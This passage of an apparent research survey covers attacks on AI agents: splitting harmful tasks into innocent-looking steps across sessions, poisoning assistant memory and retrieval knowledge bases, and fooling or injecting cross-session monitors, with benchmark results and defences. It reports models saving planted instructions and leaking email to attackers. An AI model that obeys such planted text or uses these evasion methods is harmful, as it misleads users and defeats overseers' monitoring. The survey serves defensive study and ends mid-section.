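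Each agent received every task in both forms. In the divided form, the researchers erased the conversation after each request, to imitate an attacker who uses a new account for every step. The agent could learn about earlier steps only from what they left behind, such as a saved file. An attack counted as a full success only if it passed every checkpoint, such as a check that a certain row was now in a database. Fixed rules decided about three-quarters of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o helped judge the rest. The table gives the results in percent.

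| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Full success, whole | Full success, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

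Six of the seven agents refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the divided ones, even though refusing a single step counted as refusing the task. Their full success rate rose from at most 2.8 percent to between 42.7 and 68.3 percent. The exception, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small open model that refused relatively few tasks even when they were undivided.

A single request for the final goal almost never succeeds in DecompBench, though it usually did in STAC, and nearly all of DecompBench's success comes from dividing the task. The most likely reason is that its undivided tasks are blatant crimes. When Kothamasu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on MT-AgentRisk, which adapts existing tasks that weren't designed to be divided, dividing them raised the success rate only from 32.6 to 48.5 percent.

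DecompBench contains only tasks designed to be divided, so it does not estimate how many harmful tasks an attacker could divide. It also never gives the agent the same harmless-looking requests in one continuous conversation, so the results cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of erasing the history. The attacker's position is only partly realistic. GPT-4o knew the names of the company's files and tables, as an insider might, but it wrote all the requests in advance and could not rephrase one that the agent refused or repair a step that went wrong.

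An attacker who has a model with no safety training might not need to split up a harmful task. To test this, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whose tendency to refuse had been removed. It attempted all 253 and completed none. This supports the idea that the attacker gains something from a stronger, safety-trained model, but such a small model is a weak comparison. The larger Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7 percent of the whole tasks.

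### Why the remaining attacks failed

Refusals accounted for between 2.8 and 32.1 percent of the failed divided attacks, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent attempted the task but made mistakes, such as sending malformed commands to a database or misreading a value from an earlier step and passing on the wrong one. More capable agents should make fewer such mistakes, which would make these attacks more likely to succeed.

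Yet GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records and attribute this to overthinking, but their figures suggest that caution also played a part. Every task ends in full success, a refusal or an error, so we can calculate how much of each gap comes from refusals. They account for about half of the gap between the two OpenAI models and a third of the gap between the two Claude models. A failed attack may still have done harm, since Claude Opus 5 fully completed 42.7 percent of the divided tasks but passed 61.9 percent of all the checkpoints.

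Filters on the incoming requests would have stopped few of these attacks. Three guard models, including a version of Llama Guard, checked all 1,522 subtasks one at a time and classified about 97 percent as benign. A human annotator agreed with 95 to 99 percent of their labels in a sample of 150. A filter can interrupt an attack by catching any one of its steps, but each guard flagged only about 41 to 53 subtasks. Even if every flagged subtask belonged to a different attack, blocking them would have interrupted at most about a fifth of the 253 attacks.

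### What a single session leaves out

A monitor that reads only one session cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest employee if both send the same request and nothing else. They differ in what they do with the answer. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, gives the example of an attacker who reconstructs a company's organization chart from hundreds of ordinary questions. A new employee might ask many of the same questions, so a stricter monitor would block both.

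Listing the techniques that an account uses is not much more revealing. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores from 0 to 100 to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The 2025 espionage group scored 100, but it used about 30 recognized attack techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk accounts did, so a count of techniques would not have singled it out. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because of how it linked the steps together. The score alone cannot establish this, because it also takes into account who the attackers were and what damage they did, and a state-backed group that broke into government networks would rank high on both.

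### Monitors that remember

The obvious defense is to let the monitor read more than one session. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced "stateful defenses," which track a user's stream of requests instead of evaluating each one separately. In the version that Kothamasu and colleagues describe, the monitor keeps the user's most recent requests and checks whether they add up to something harmful. This helps as long as the attacker uses only one account and finishes before the earliest requests drop out of the record.

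Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to connect requests across accounts. They first built an attack in which a weaker model that knows the goal assigns narrow jobs, presented as routine engineering, to stronger agents that don't know it. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard security puzzles alone, but 37 to 40 percent with the stronger agents' help. An ordinary monitor almost always caught attacks that divided a task within one conversation, but caught only about 20 percent of the distributed ones.

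Their own monitor first scores each request for suspicion, as an ordinary monitor would. It then groups the agent's context with similar ones from other accounts, matching them by meaning, as a knowledge-base search does. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Few requests reach this last stage, so about 99 percent of traffic passes through with almost no delay.

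Brown and colleagues tested the new monitor by mixing attacks into benign conversations. With ten benign conversations for each malicious one, it caught 81.1 to 87.2 percent of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.35 to 3.09 percent of the benign conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75.0 percent of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.72 percent of the benign conversations. With a hundred benign conversations for each malicious one, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent of the campaigns and the ordinary one caught 55 percent. Both wrongly refused something in 1.47 percent of the benign conversations.

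That improvement is useful but smaller than the earlier 20 percent figure suggests. In this test, a campaign counted as caught once the monitor blocked any of its requests, which may be why the ordinary monitor did so much better. A real service also has far more than a hundred honest conversations for each malicious one, and the advantage shrinks as that ratio grows. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

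The developers also let six testers attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The testers found that they could delay detection by making related requests look less alike, so the developers changed the design. The monitor was built to find divided tasks, but it unexpectedly caught many ordinary jailbreaks too, because people who attempt jailbreaks tend to reuse variations of the same text, even under new accounts.

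### A benchmark for attacks across sessions

Azarafrooz's April 2026 benchmark compares three ways of reading session logs. It contains 26 attacks, each spread through a log of about 20 to 40 sessions of mostly ordinary work. Another 28 logs contain no attack, but half of them resemble one, for example because a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request to approve. All three monitors use Claude Sonnet 4.6. One reads each session separately, another reads the whole log at once, and the third reads only the 50 entries that a separate program has ranked as most unusual.

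Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the sessions that the one-session monitor had flagged, making up to six attempts to get them past it. The rewrites had to preserve concrete evidence such as file names and web addresses.

| What the monitor reads | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False alarms, ordinary logs | False alarms, attack-like logs |
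|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Giving the model the full log did not help, even though the longest log took up less than 15 percent of its context window. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, meaning that the log contains all the signs of an attack but ordinary work outweighs them in the model's overall judgement. Giving the model only the most unusual entries worked better and caused fewer false alarms.

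Selection has a smaller advantage on the attacks that matter most here, the 12 of 26 that no longer contained any session that looked suspicious on its own after the rewriting. Going by Azarafrooz's lists of missed attacks, the whole-log monitor caught five of those 12 and the selective monitor caught six. Most of the selective monitor's lead came from the other 14 attacks, in which at least one session still looked suspicious. It caught 13 of those, compared with eight for the whole-log monitor. Selection therefore seems good at keeping a suspicious session from being overlooked among many others, but there is much less evidence that it can recognize a harmful goal split across sessions that all look innocent.

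Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every figure as directional rather than precise. The logs are synthetic, all the models come from one company, and nobody tuned the prompts. The sample also includes only 26 attacks, so most of the differences between monitors could be due to chance.

A language model that monitors logs may read text written by an attacker, so it is also open to prompt injection. Azarafrooz warns that fragments from separate sessions can form an instruction to the monitor once someone joins them. In the exercise by Brown and colleagues, some testers tried to mislead the monitor with fake approvals and fake classifier results. The monitor flagged 528 of those 644 sessions, or 82 percent.

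### Privacy, borrowed identities and other providers

Every monitor of this type has to store conversations and compare them. A provider looking for links between accounts must compare the work of people with no connection to one another, and may examine an honest user's transcript because a stranger wrote something similar. People whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security testers, would attract the most attention. Even a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3 percent affects many people on a large service.

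The provider also cannot be sure which accounts belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies for blocking divided tasks when the service could not reliably link the attacker's accounts. None of the policies both stopped the attacks and kept false refusals low. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would reduce users' privacy somewhat and exclude some people.

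Identity checks also fail when the attacker uses someone else's account. Criminals now steal API keys, the codes that give a company's software access to a model, and use them to run their own work. Anthropic describes one political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The provider sees the activity under the rightful owner's name, mixed with that owner's normal traffic. A monitor that relies on an account's history may compare the attack with months of honest use, or count it against the victim.

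Some of the stolen keys came from several AI providers. If a group spreads its tasks among those companies, each has only part of the record. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only what the espionage group did with Claude. Companies can share what they learn about known attackers, as Anthropic says it does, but to find an unknown attacker they would have to pool customers' conversations, which would worsen the privacy problem.

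The organization under attack may be better placed to connect the steps. In DecompBench, the steps share no conversation, but they all affect one company's databases, files and repositories. The company could examine those changes together, regardless of which accounts or models the attacker used. It would need records that the attacker cannot alter, since almost a quarter of the benchmark's tasks consist of tampering with audit records or other evidence. This approach also would not detect an attacker who only collects harmless answers and combines them on another computer.

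## A false memory planted in one session and used in another

In DecompBench, the agent keeps no memory of earlier requests. An assistant with saved memories carries text from one session to the next, so an attacker only has to get a false note into memory. When the user later makes an ordinary request, the assistant loads the note into the model's context, and the model may treat it as something the user once said.

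### How assistants save and retrieve memories

Some assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, give the model a memory tool, which it calls with the text to save. Others use a memory manager, a separate program built around a second model, which reads the conversation afterwards and extracts facts to save. Mem0 is a widely used open-source memory manager.

An agent can save something to memory without being asked. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four occasions when an agent saves information. The agent may read an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing rule to keep whatever looks important, compress a long conversation when the context fills up, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The attacker's text has to sound like an order only in the first case. In the other three, a plain false statement can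 succeed if it looks useful or appears several times.

The simplest memory systems put every stored memory into the context of every session. Others search for the few closest in meaning to the user's request, as a knowledge-base search does, or have another model choose the relevant ones.

### Three things that must all happen

For the attack to work, the assistant must save the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The chance of success is therefore a product:

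P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if saved and retrieved)

Suppose a thousand accounting agents read a Harlow Printing invoice whose hidden text claims that the user wants Harlow paid into a new account, and 800 of them save the claim. When they are later asked to pay Harlow, 720 of the 800 retrieve the claim, and 360 of the 720 use the false account. The attack has succeeded against 36 percent of the agents, but a report on the same experiment could truthfully give a rate of 80 percent for saving, 90 percent for retrieval or 50 percent for use.

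The result also depends on what the user asks for. If the next request is to book a meeting room, hardly any agent will retrieve the claim, but each new payment to Harlow is another chance for the money to be misdirected. An agent that has saved the claim has a 45 percent chance of misdirecting any one payment. If payments were independent, about 95 percent of those agents, or 760 of the original thousand, would misdirect at least one of five payments. The total can never exceed 800, because the other 200 agents did not save the claim.

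### Seven hundred poisoned documents

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage on six models from early 2026. Their attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and cannot see the system instructions, the stored memories or the later conversation.

The researchers first searched for wording that would make an assistant save a false fact. One model proposed versions, and a second examined the failures and suggested reasons for them. This produced a reusable template that works with many documents and false facts. The attacker can also rephrase the false fact to resemble the user's probable requests, so that a search by meaning is more likely to return it.

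The main test used 700 pairs, each with a document and a goal, and drew the documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the false fact was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, for example by making it send files to an outside address. A save counted only if a judge model found that the stored text kept the attacker's meaning.

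For the later stages, the researchers used 400 of the goals and started new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory and half were not. They tested the goals about actions in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

The table gives results in percent. The first two columns of figures are for tests where the model saved memories with its own tool. The last two columns show the share of all attempts that passed all three stages when the later request was related and a separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

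| Model | Personal facts saved | Action goals saved | Full success, personal facts | Full success, action goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | n/a | n/a |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 73.9 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 52.0 | 3.0 |

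GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false personal fact, but the full attack succeeded against it in 58 percent of cases. Gemini saved fewer but used them more readily, so the full attack succeeded against it more often. Multiplying the columns does not give the exact success rate for the full attack, because the full test used one fixed version of the attack, which planted fewer action goals in some models (80 percent instead of 97 in GPT-5.4).

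When the later request had nothing to do with the false memory, full success fell to between 0 and 1 percent for personal facts and between 0 and 5 percent for actions. A system that puts every memory into every session is more exposed, with up to 11 percent of the action attacks succeeding even when the request was unrelated.

Claude rarely acted on false memories, almost entirely because it rarely saved them. In the full test with related requests, it saved only three of 100 false memories and acted on all three. Pulipaka and colleagues mention 15 successes in the 200 samples, but these are saves, and the number matches their count of samples in which any version of the attack worked. The main attack produced 13 saves. Claude also often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction, whereas most other models ignored a failed attack without mentioning it.

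The paper's best-known figure, 60 to 89 percent, measures only the last stage, which is how often an agent acted on a false memory already in its context when the user's request was related. Retrieval was higher, at 94 to 98 percent, although the paper's introduction calls the 60 to 89 percent figure the retrieval rate. To measure use separately, the researchers themselves placed the memories. Claude had agreed to save only 56.5 percent of the action goals, even when the user asked directly, so the researchers used another model's wording for the rest. Claude's 60 percent therefore includes memories that it would have refused to create.

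Refusal at the saving stage also matters because goals that involve stealing data, though among the hardest to plant, were the ones every model carried out most often once they were in memory. A model that recognizes a suspicious instruction in a document may not recognize the same instruction when it is stored as a preference.

### How much depends on the setup

Each of these rates applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and memory software. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed each company's setup largely from leaked system instructions. GPT-5.5 saved almost everything in a ChatGPT-style setup but less in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. The wording of the attack also mattered. An older attack, which hides the false fact in an invented customer review, succeeded 4.2 percent of the time on GPT-5.5, compared with 99.8 percent for the new template.

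With a separate memory manager, every model saved fewer false memories. The manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so a false fact had to appear in the answer before it could be saved. The rate for personal facts was 75.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 13.6 percent for Claude. The rate also depended on the choice of manager. From the same GPT-5.4 conversations, a manager built on Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 27.1 percent of the false facts, and one built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved 75.7 percent.

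The researchers also tried attacks by hand on the companies' real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the simulation, so these results show that success there carries over to the real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would work.

### Saving without acting

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measures how often a model that has stored an attacker's instruction later follows it. The agent's document collection contains a false compliance memo that tells it to copy outgoing emails to an outside address, and a second planted document that supports the memo. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions follow, and in the fourth the user asks for a draft of a status email. The attack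 succeeds if the agent sends mail to the attacker. Getting the instruction into memory is much easier here than in *Hidden in Memory*, because the user asks the agent to save the rules.

Leong tested 29 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them ten times. Seven leaked the email in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven leaked it less often. GPT-5.5 stored the address in 37 of 40 runs but leaked the email in only eight, while GPT-5.4 stored the address in all 40 and never leaked the email.

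GPT-5.4 had sent no emails to anyone, so its result is not good evidence of resistance at the last stage. The user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content for it. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 leaked in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also never leaked in 40 earlier runs, leaked in five and six of 20 runs, respectively.

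Two other mistakes had made the threat look weaker than it was. An early test of 21 models found no leaks in 210 runs because the agents could not retrieve the malicious document. In a later version, a bug discarded the attacker's instruction during saving. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it.

Counting every call to the memory tool as a success can also overstate how often the attack poisons memory. Three models called the tool in most runs but never stored the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 stored it only as part of a security warning, and GPT-5.6-sol often added that someone should verify the rule before using it.

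### Why some agents are easier to poison

Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their benchmark contains 3,240 attacks of six types. Some attacks directly command the agent to remember something, while others state false facts and contain no instruction. For example, a network guide might state that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain site.

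On average, OpenClaw saved the false memory in 34 percent of cases, and 17 percent of the saved memories influenced a later session. For Hermes the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes.

Hermes has a broader rule than OpenClaw about what to save, and it compresses its history more often. It also loads its saved memories automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only when the model runs a search. These features are meant to help Hermes improve with use, but they also make it vulnerable to attacks that contain no command. Hermes saved 64.5 percent of the plain false facts, compared with 8.3 percent for OpenClaw.

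When an agent automatically stores everything it reads, an attacker needs to do little more than get it to read a false claim. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked five agent designs that process a user's email. In one example, a message claims that a colleague's address has changed. About 98 percent of their attacks reached memory, and about 60 percent influenced later behaviour.

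### How a poisoned entry persists and spreads

Most of these experiments cover one later session. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed poisoned entries over longer series of sessions. Their benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks in separate sessions that share one memory. Of these trajectories, 93 stay within one kind of work (office tasks, travel, banking or messaging) and the other 62 mix all four.

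The attacker only adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session. The researchers then checked every session to see whether the retrieved memories contained the poison and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as transferring money or recommending a particular hotel. They tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. They also created an improved attack by having a stronger model revise the text for each memory system after practice runs in a separate environment.

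The table gives results in percent for the 93 trajectories within one kind of work. Every column except the last refers to the original attack.

| Memory system | What the agent receives from memory | Poison saved | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the attacker's behaviour | Same, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on sessions, with linked notes | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
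| Memora | Facts, with the sessions they came from | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | A standing summary and search results | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | Facts about how people and things are related | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Attacks on later tasks succeeded least often with Graphiti, even though it almost always saved the poison. Graphiti stores the full record of a session but gives the agent only short facts extracted from it. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues examined, the stored record contained the poison word for word, but none of the returned facts did. Graphiti also had the lowest attack success rate on later tasks with each of the three other models tested.

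Mem0 saved the poison least often, because it extracts facts from a session and sometimes leaves out the attacker's text. A-MEM returns much of the original text. Memora can retrieve a harmless fact and then add the session it came from, including the poison. The researchers compared complete systems, which also return different amounts of text, so storage design may not explain the whole difference.

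Extraction gives less protection against an attacker who plans for it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, argue that earlier attacks fail against extraction because the manager drops the trigger, rewrites it or separates it from the harmful content. Their attack puts both in one coherent statement and makes the trigger resemble a name, because managers tend to copy names exactly. It succeeded up to 95 percent of the time.

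MemoryDojo also distinguishes between persistence, where a later session retrieves the original poisoned entry, and propagation, where it retrieves a new entry that contains the poison. For example, an agent retrieves a false rule about payments and follows it, and the memory system then saves a record of the completed payment that looks like a precedent. In A-MEM, about 40 percent of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one propagated entry under the original attack, compared with 63 percent under the improved attack. In Letta, the share rose from 23 to 54 percent.

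The improved attack was often less visible in the first session. With A-MEM, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 19 percent of the sessions where it first read the text, but it did so in at least one later task in 71 percent of trajectories. Someone who watched only the first session would have missed most of these attacks.

Memory is harder to poison when it already holds many harmless conversations. In half of the mixed trajectories, it held about 48 of them when the poison arrived. The poison had to compete with them for retrieval, and between 0 and 5.3 percent of later tasks showed the attacker's behaviour. Letta, which had been among the most exposed systems, had no affected tasks. Memora had the highest rate, 5.3 percent of tasks, but these were spread so widely that 45 percent of its runs had at least one affected task.

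Memory systems that resist poisoning better may be worse at recalling legitimate information. At the end of these runs, the researchers asked a question about the earlier conversations. A-MEM and Memora, which returned poison most often, supported correct answers 77 and 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Graphiti and 64 percent for Mem0. There were only 31 different questions, so the differences are uncertain.

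### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of such attempts outside the laboratory comes from ordinary businesses. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages and emails with links for summarizing an article. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

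Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. One of the companies sold security products. Free software produces such links automatically and is advertised to website owners as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

These are attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many changed a memory or a later recommendation. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Still, the aim is realistic. In *Hidden in Memory*, commercial goals were among the easiest to plant, and false preferences for a product or brand had the highest average rate of use. A user who receives a biased recommendation weeks later has little reason to connect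 it with clicking a summary button.

Unlike a poisoned document, the prompt arrives in the box where the user types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own request. A defence that distrusts only documents and tool results would not apply to it.

### Screening what the assistant saves

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories on the basis of a document alone. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a short warning hardly helped the GPT models: GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6 percent of the false personal facts. A longer warning, which software refined against repeated attacks, reduced GPT-5.5's rate to 1.2 percent. It also cut Kimi's rate from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but a new attack developed against the warning raised that to 64.6 percent. Combining a short warning with markers around outside text kept Kimi's rate to 3 percent even against the new attack, but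 DeepSeek saved more than half of the false facts. No single version worked well for all six models.

The warnings seemed to interfere little with normal use, because the models still saved what users directly asked them to save. But that test does not cover a user who uploads a CV and expects the assistant to learn from it, which closely resembles an attack.

Filters that look for malicious text have trouble detecting false facts that contain no instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four defences designed against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84 percent of attacks with recognizable commands or repetition but only 42.5 percent of those without them, and it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless text. Another, CommandSans, caught 52 percent of attacks overall but wrongly flagged 45 percent of harmless text. Retraining on memory attacks did little to improve overall detection.

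A stronger model makes a better filter. In Leong's experiments, a small judge model let the false compliance memo through all 360 times, while three leading models identified it as malicious. But running a leading model on every document adds cost and delay.

### Screening what the assistant retrieves

A system can also check memories when it retrieves them. Torres and colleagues combine a stricter rule for saving memories with a screen that removes retrieved ones containing hidden instructions. They report a large reduction in successful attacks with little loss of the agent's usefulness. A false address for a colleague is harder for such a screen to catch, because nothing in the note shows that the address is wrong.

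Leong tested a blunter defense, removing the tool for reading memories. In the main experiment, this stopped the attack on all eight open models that had leaked when the tool was available. But the agent loses the benefit of memory, and one model no longer attempted the user's email at all when it could not read its notes. Three other models, running on a commercial service, got around the restriction in some or most runs by finding the malicious document again and reading the instruction there.

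A less restrictive version leaves the tool in place but deletes any email address from retrieved notes unless the user has just mentioned that address. This cut leaks from 100 percent to zero on the three models for which Leong could interpret the results. But the filter would also remove genuine addresses that the user had asked the assistant to remember, and an attacker could get past it by disguising an address.

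### Recording where a memory came from

Dash and colleagues propose storing the origin of each memory so that the system can discount or ignore notes based on outside text, but they have not tested this. In the example of the colleague's changed address, the note would show that the claim came from an email, not from the user. Some systems track the origin of all data, not just memories.

But the label has to stay attached through every later change. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory and saves a record of the task, the record comes from the agent's own work, so it will look more trustworthy than the poisoned memory unless the system also notes which memories influenced the task. Recommendation links are also a problem, because a simple label would name the user as the source.

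### Asking the user

Most assistants let users view and delete their memories, and Microsoft advises people to do so regularly, especially after clicking a suspicious link. This takes no computing power, but the user has to notice a false entry among many true ones, and a false preference for one supplier may look plausible. Deleting the original entry is not enough if the system has made copies.

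An assistant could instead ask for approval before each save. Frequent questions would annoy users and might teach them to agree without reading. Attackers can also exploit careless agreement. In one attack that Dash and colleagues tested, a planted instruction takes effect when the user next gives an ordinary affirmative reply. It reached memory in 68 percent of attempts on OpenClaw and 76 percent on Hermes. The assistant therefore needs to show the exact text of the proposed memory and its source, and to treat only a reply to that specific request as approval.

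## Poisoned documents and tool descriptions that act only on matching requests

To poison a saved memory, an attacker has to get the assistant to write a false note. Many agents also read text that other people write, such as a firm's supplier files, a copy of Wikipedia or the descriptions of connected tools. An attacker who can edit one of these sources can plant text there directly. The planted text has no effect until someone makes a request that matches it.

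### How a search chooses what the model reads

A knowledge base may hold millions of documents, of which the model can usefully read only a few at a time. The search chooses them by comparing the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a program called an encoder produces for the question and for each document. The score of a document D for a question Q is

S(Q, D) = sim(f(Q), g(D))

where f and g are the encoders for questions and documents (often the same one) and sim measures how close two vectors are. A common choice is the dot product: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. The search returns the k documents with the highest scores.

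Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose an encoder produces only two. A clerk asks which account to use for Harlow Printing, and the encoder turns the question into (0.80, 0.60). In this example, k is 2.

| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's note with a false account number | (0.72, 0.69) | 0.99 |
| Email about paying Harlow, with no account number | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
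| Harlow's true bank details | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Staff holiday rota | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 |

Before the attack, the model reads the email and the true bank details. Once the attacker adds the note, the note ranks first and pushes the bank details to third, outside the context. The only account number the model now reads is the false one, although the true record remains unaltered in the knowledge base.

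### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that each planted document must meet. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and can add documents to the knowledge base but cannot read it or query the model. The search must retrieve the document for the chosen question, and the model must give the chosen answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, because a document that only repeated the question would score very well in the search but would not give the model the false answer.

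The researchers therefore built each document from two parts. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words that stated the false answer as fact. They tested the passage by having a model answer the question from it alone, and on average needed fewer than three tries to get one that produced the false answer. In front of the passage they put text that would make the search retrieve the document. An attacker who does not know the encoder can use the question itself as this text, and one who has the encoder's parameters can optimize the wording.

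The table shows why both parts matter. The questions come from Natural Questions, a standard test set, and the knowledge base held about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, the researchers planted five documents, and the system retrieved five passages for PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model.

| Content of each planted document | Planted share of retrieved documents (%) | Attack success (%) |
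|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100 | 3 |
| The false passage only | 48 | 69 |
| Both | 96 | 97 |

The attack with both parts also succeeded on 99 percent of HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several passages, and on 91 percent of questions from MS-MARCO, which uses web pages. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88 to 99 percent when the attacker did not know the encoder.

These figures depend on the attacker planting as many documents as the system retrieves. On Natural Questions, 96 percent of the retrieved documents came from the attacker, so the experiment mostly measures what a model does when nearly all its evidence is false. It is weaker evidence of how a model weighs a false document against accurate ones.

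A model may follow such evidence even when it would answer correctly without it. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on GPT-4o, which answered 90 percent of a sample from Natural Questions correctly without any documents. With five poisoned documents per question, it answered 5 percent correctly and gave the attacker's answer to the other 95 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the flagship models of 2026 may follow poisoned documents less often.

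Unlike most prompt injections, a PoisonedRAG document contains no instruction. Zou and colleagues also planted documents that ordered the model to give the false answer. These had a lower success rate, 62 percent on the Natural Questions sample, partly because the search retrieved them less often. A filter for commands might catch these documents but, as with false memories, would probably miss a plain false statement.

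### One document instead of five

An attacker may get only one chance to edit a page or upload a file. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed each attack one document per question and tested four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Under this limit, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded only 22 to 46 percent of the time.

Newer attacks try harder to persuade, because a single poisoned document will probably appear beside honest ones. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the true answer as outdated. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, uses an invented chain of evidence with signs of authority. ToxicRAG uses a fuller story that acknowledges the true answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly accept the new one. It succeeded 86 to 91 percent of the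 time on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent on MS-MARCO.

Ranking high in the search results was not enough for an attack to succeed. On Natural Questions, the one-document version of PoisonedRAG placed a planted document first for 90 percent of questions and ToxicRAG did so for only 47 percent, but ToxicRAG succeeded at least about twice as often. When the model reads conflicting documents, a false one that explains the conflict seems to have an advantage.

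But the knowledge bases in this experiment were mostly tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues kept at most 127 honest passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half the collection was planted. The MS-MARCO collection was more realistic, with 9,139 honest passages, and there a planted document reached the top five for only 66 percent of questions. The success rate also varied between two tests with apparently the same settings. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, it was 88 percent in the main test and 71 percent in a later one. This 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack, which was never more than 11 points. The experiment supports the claim that one well-written document can be enough, but not a precise success rate or a ranking of the methods.

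### Screening documents before the model reads them

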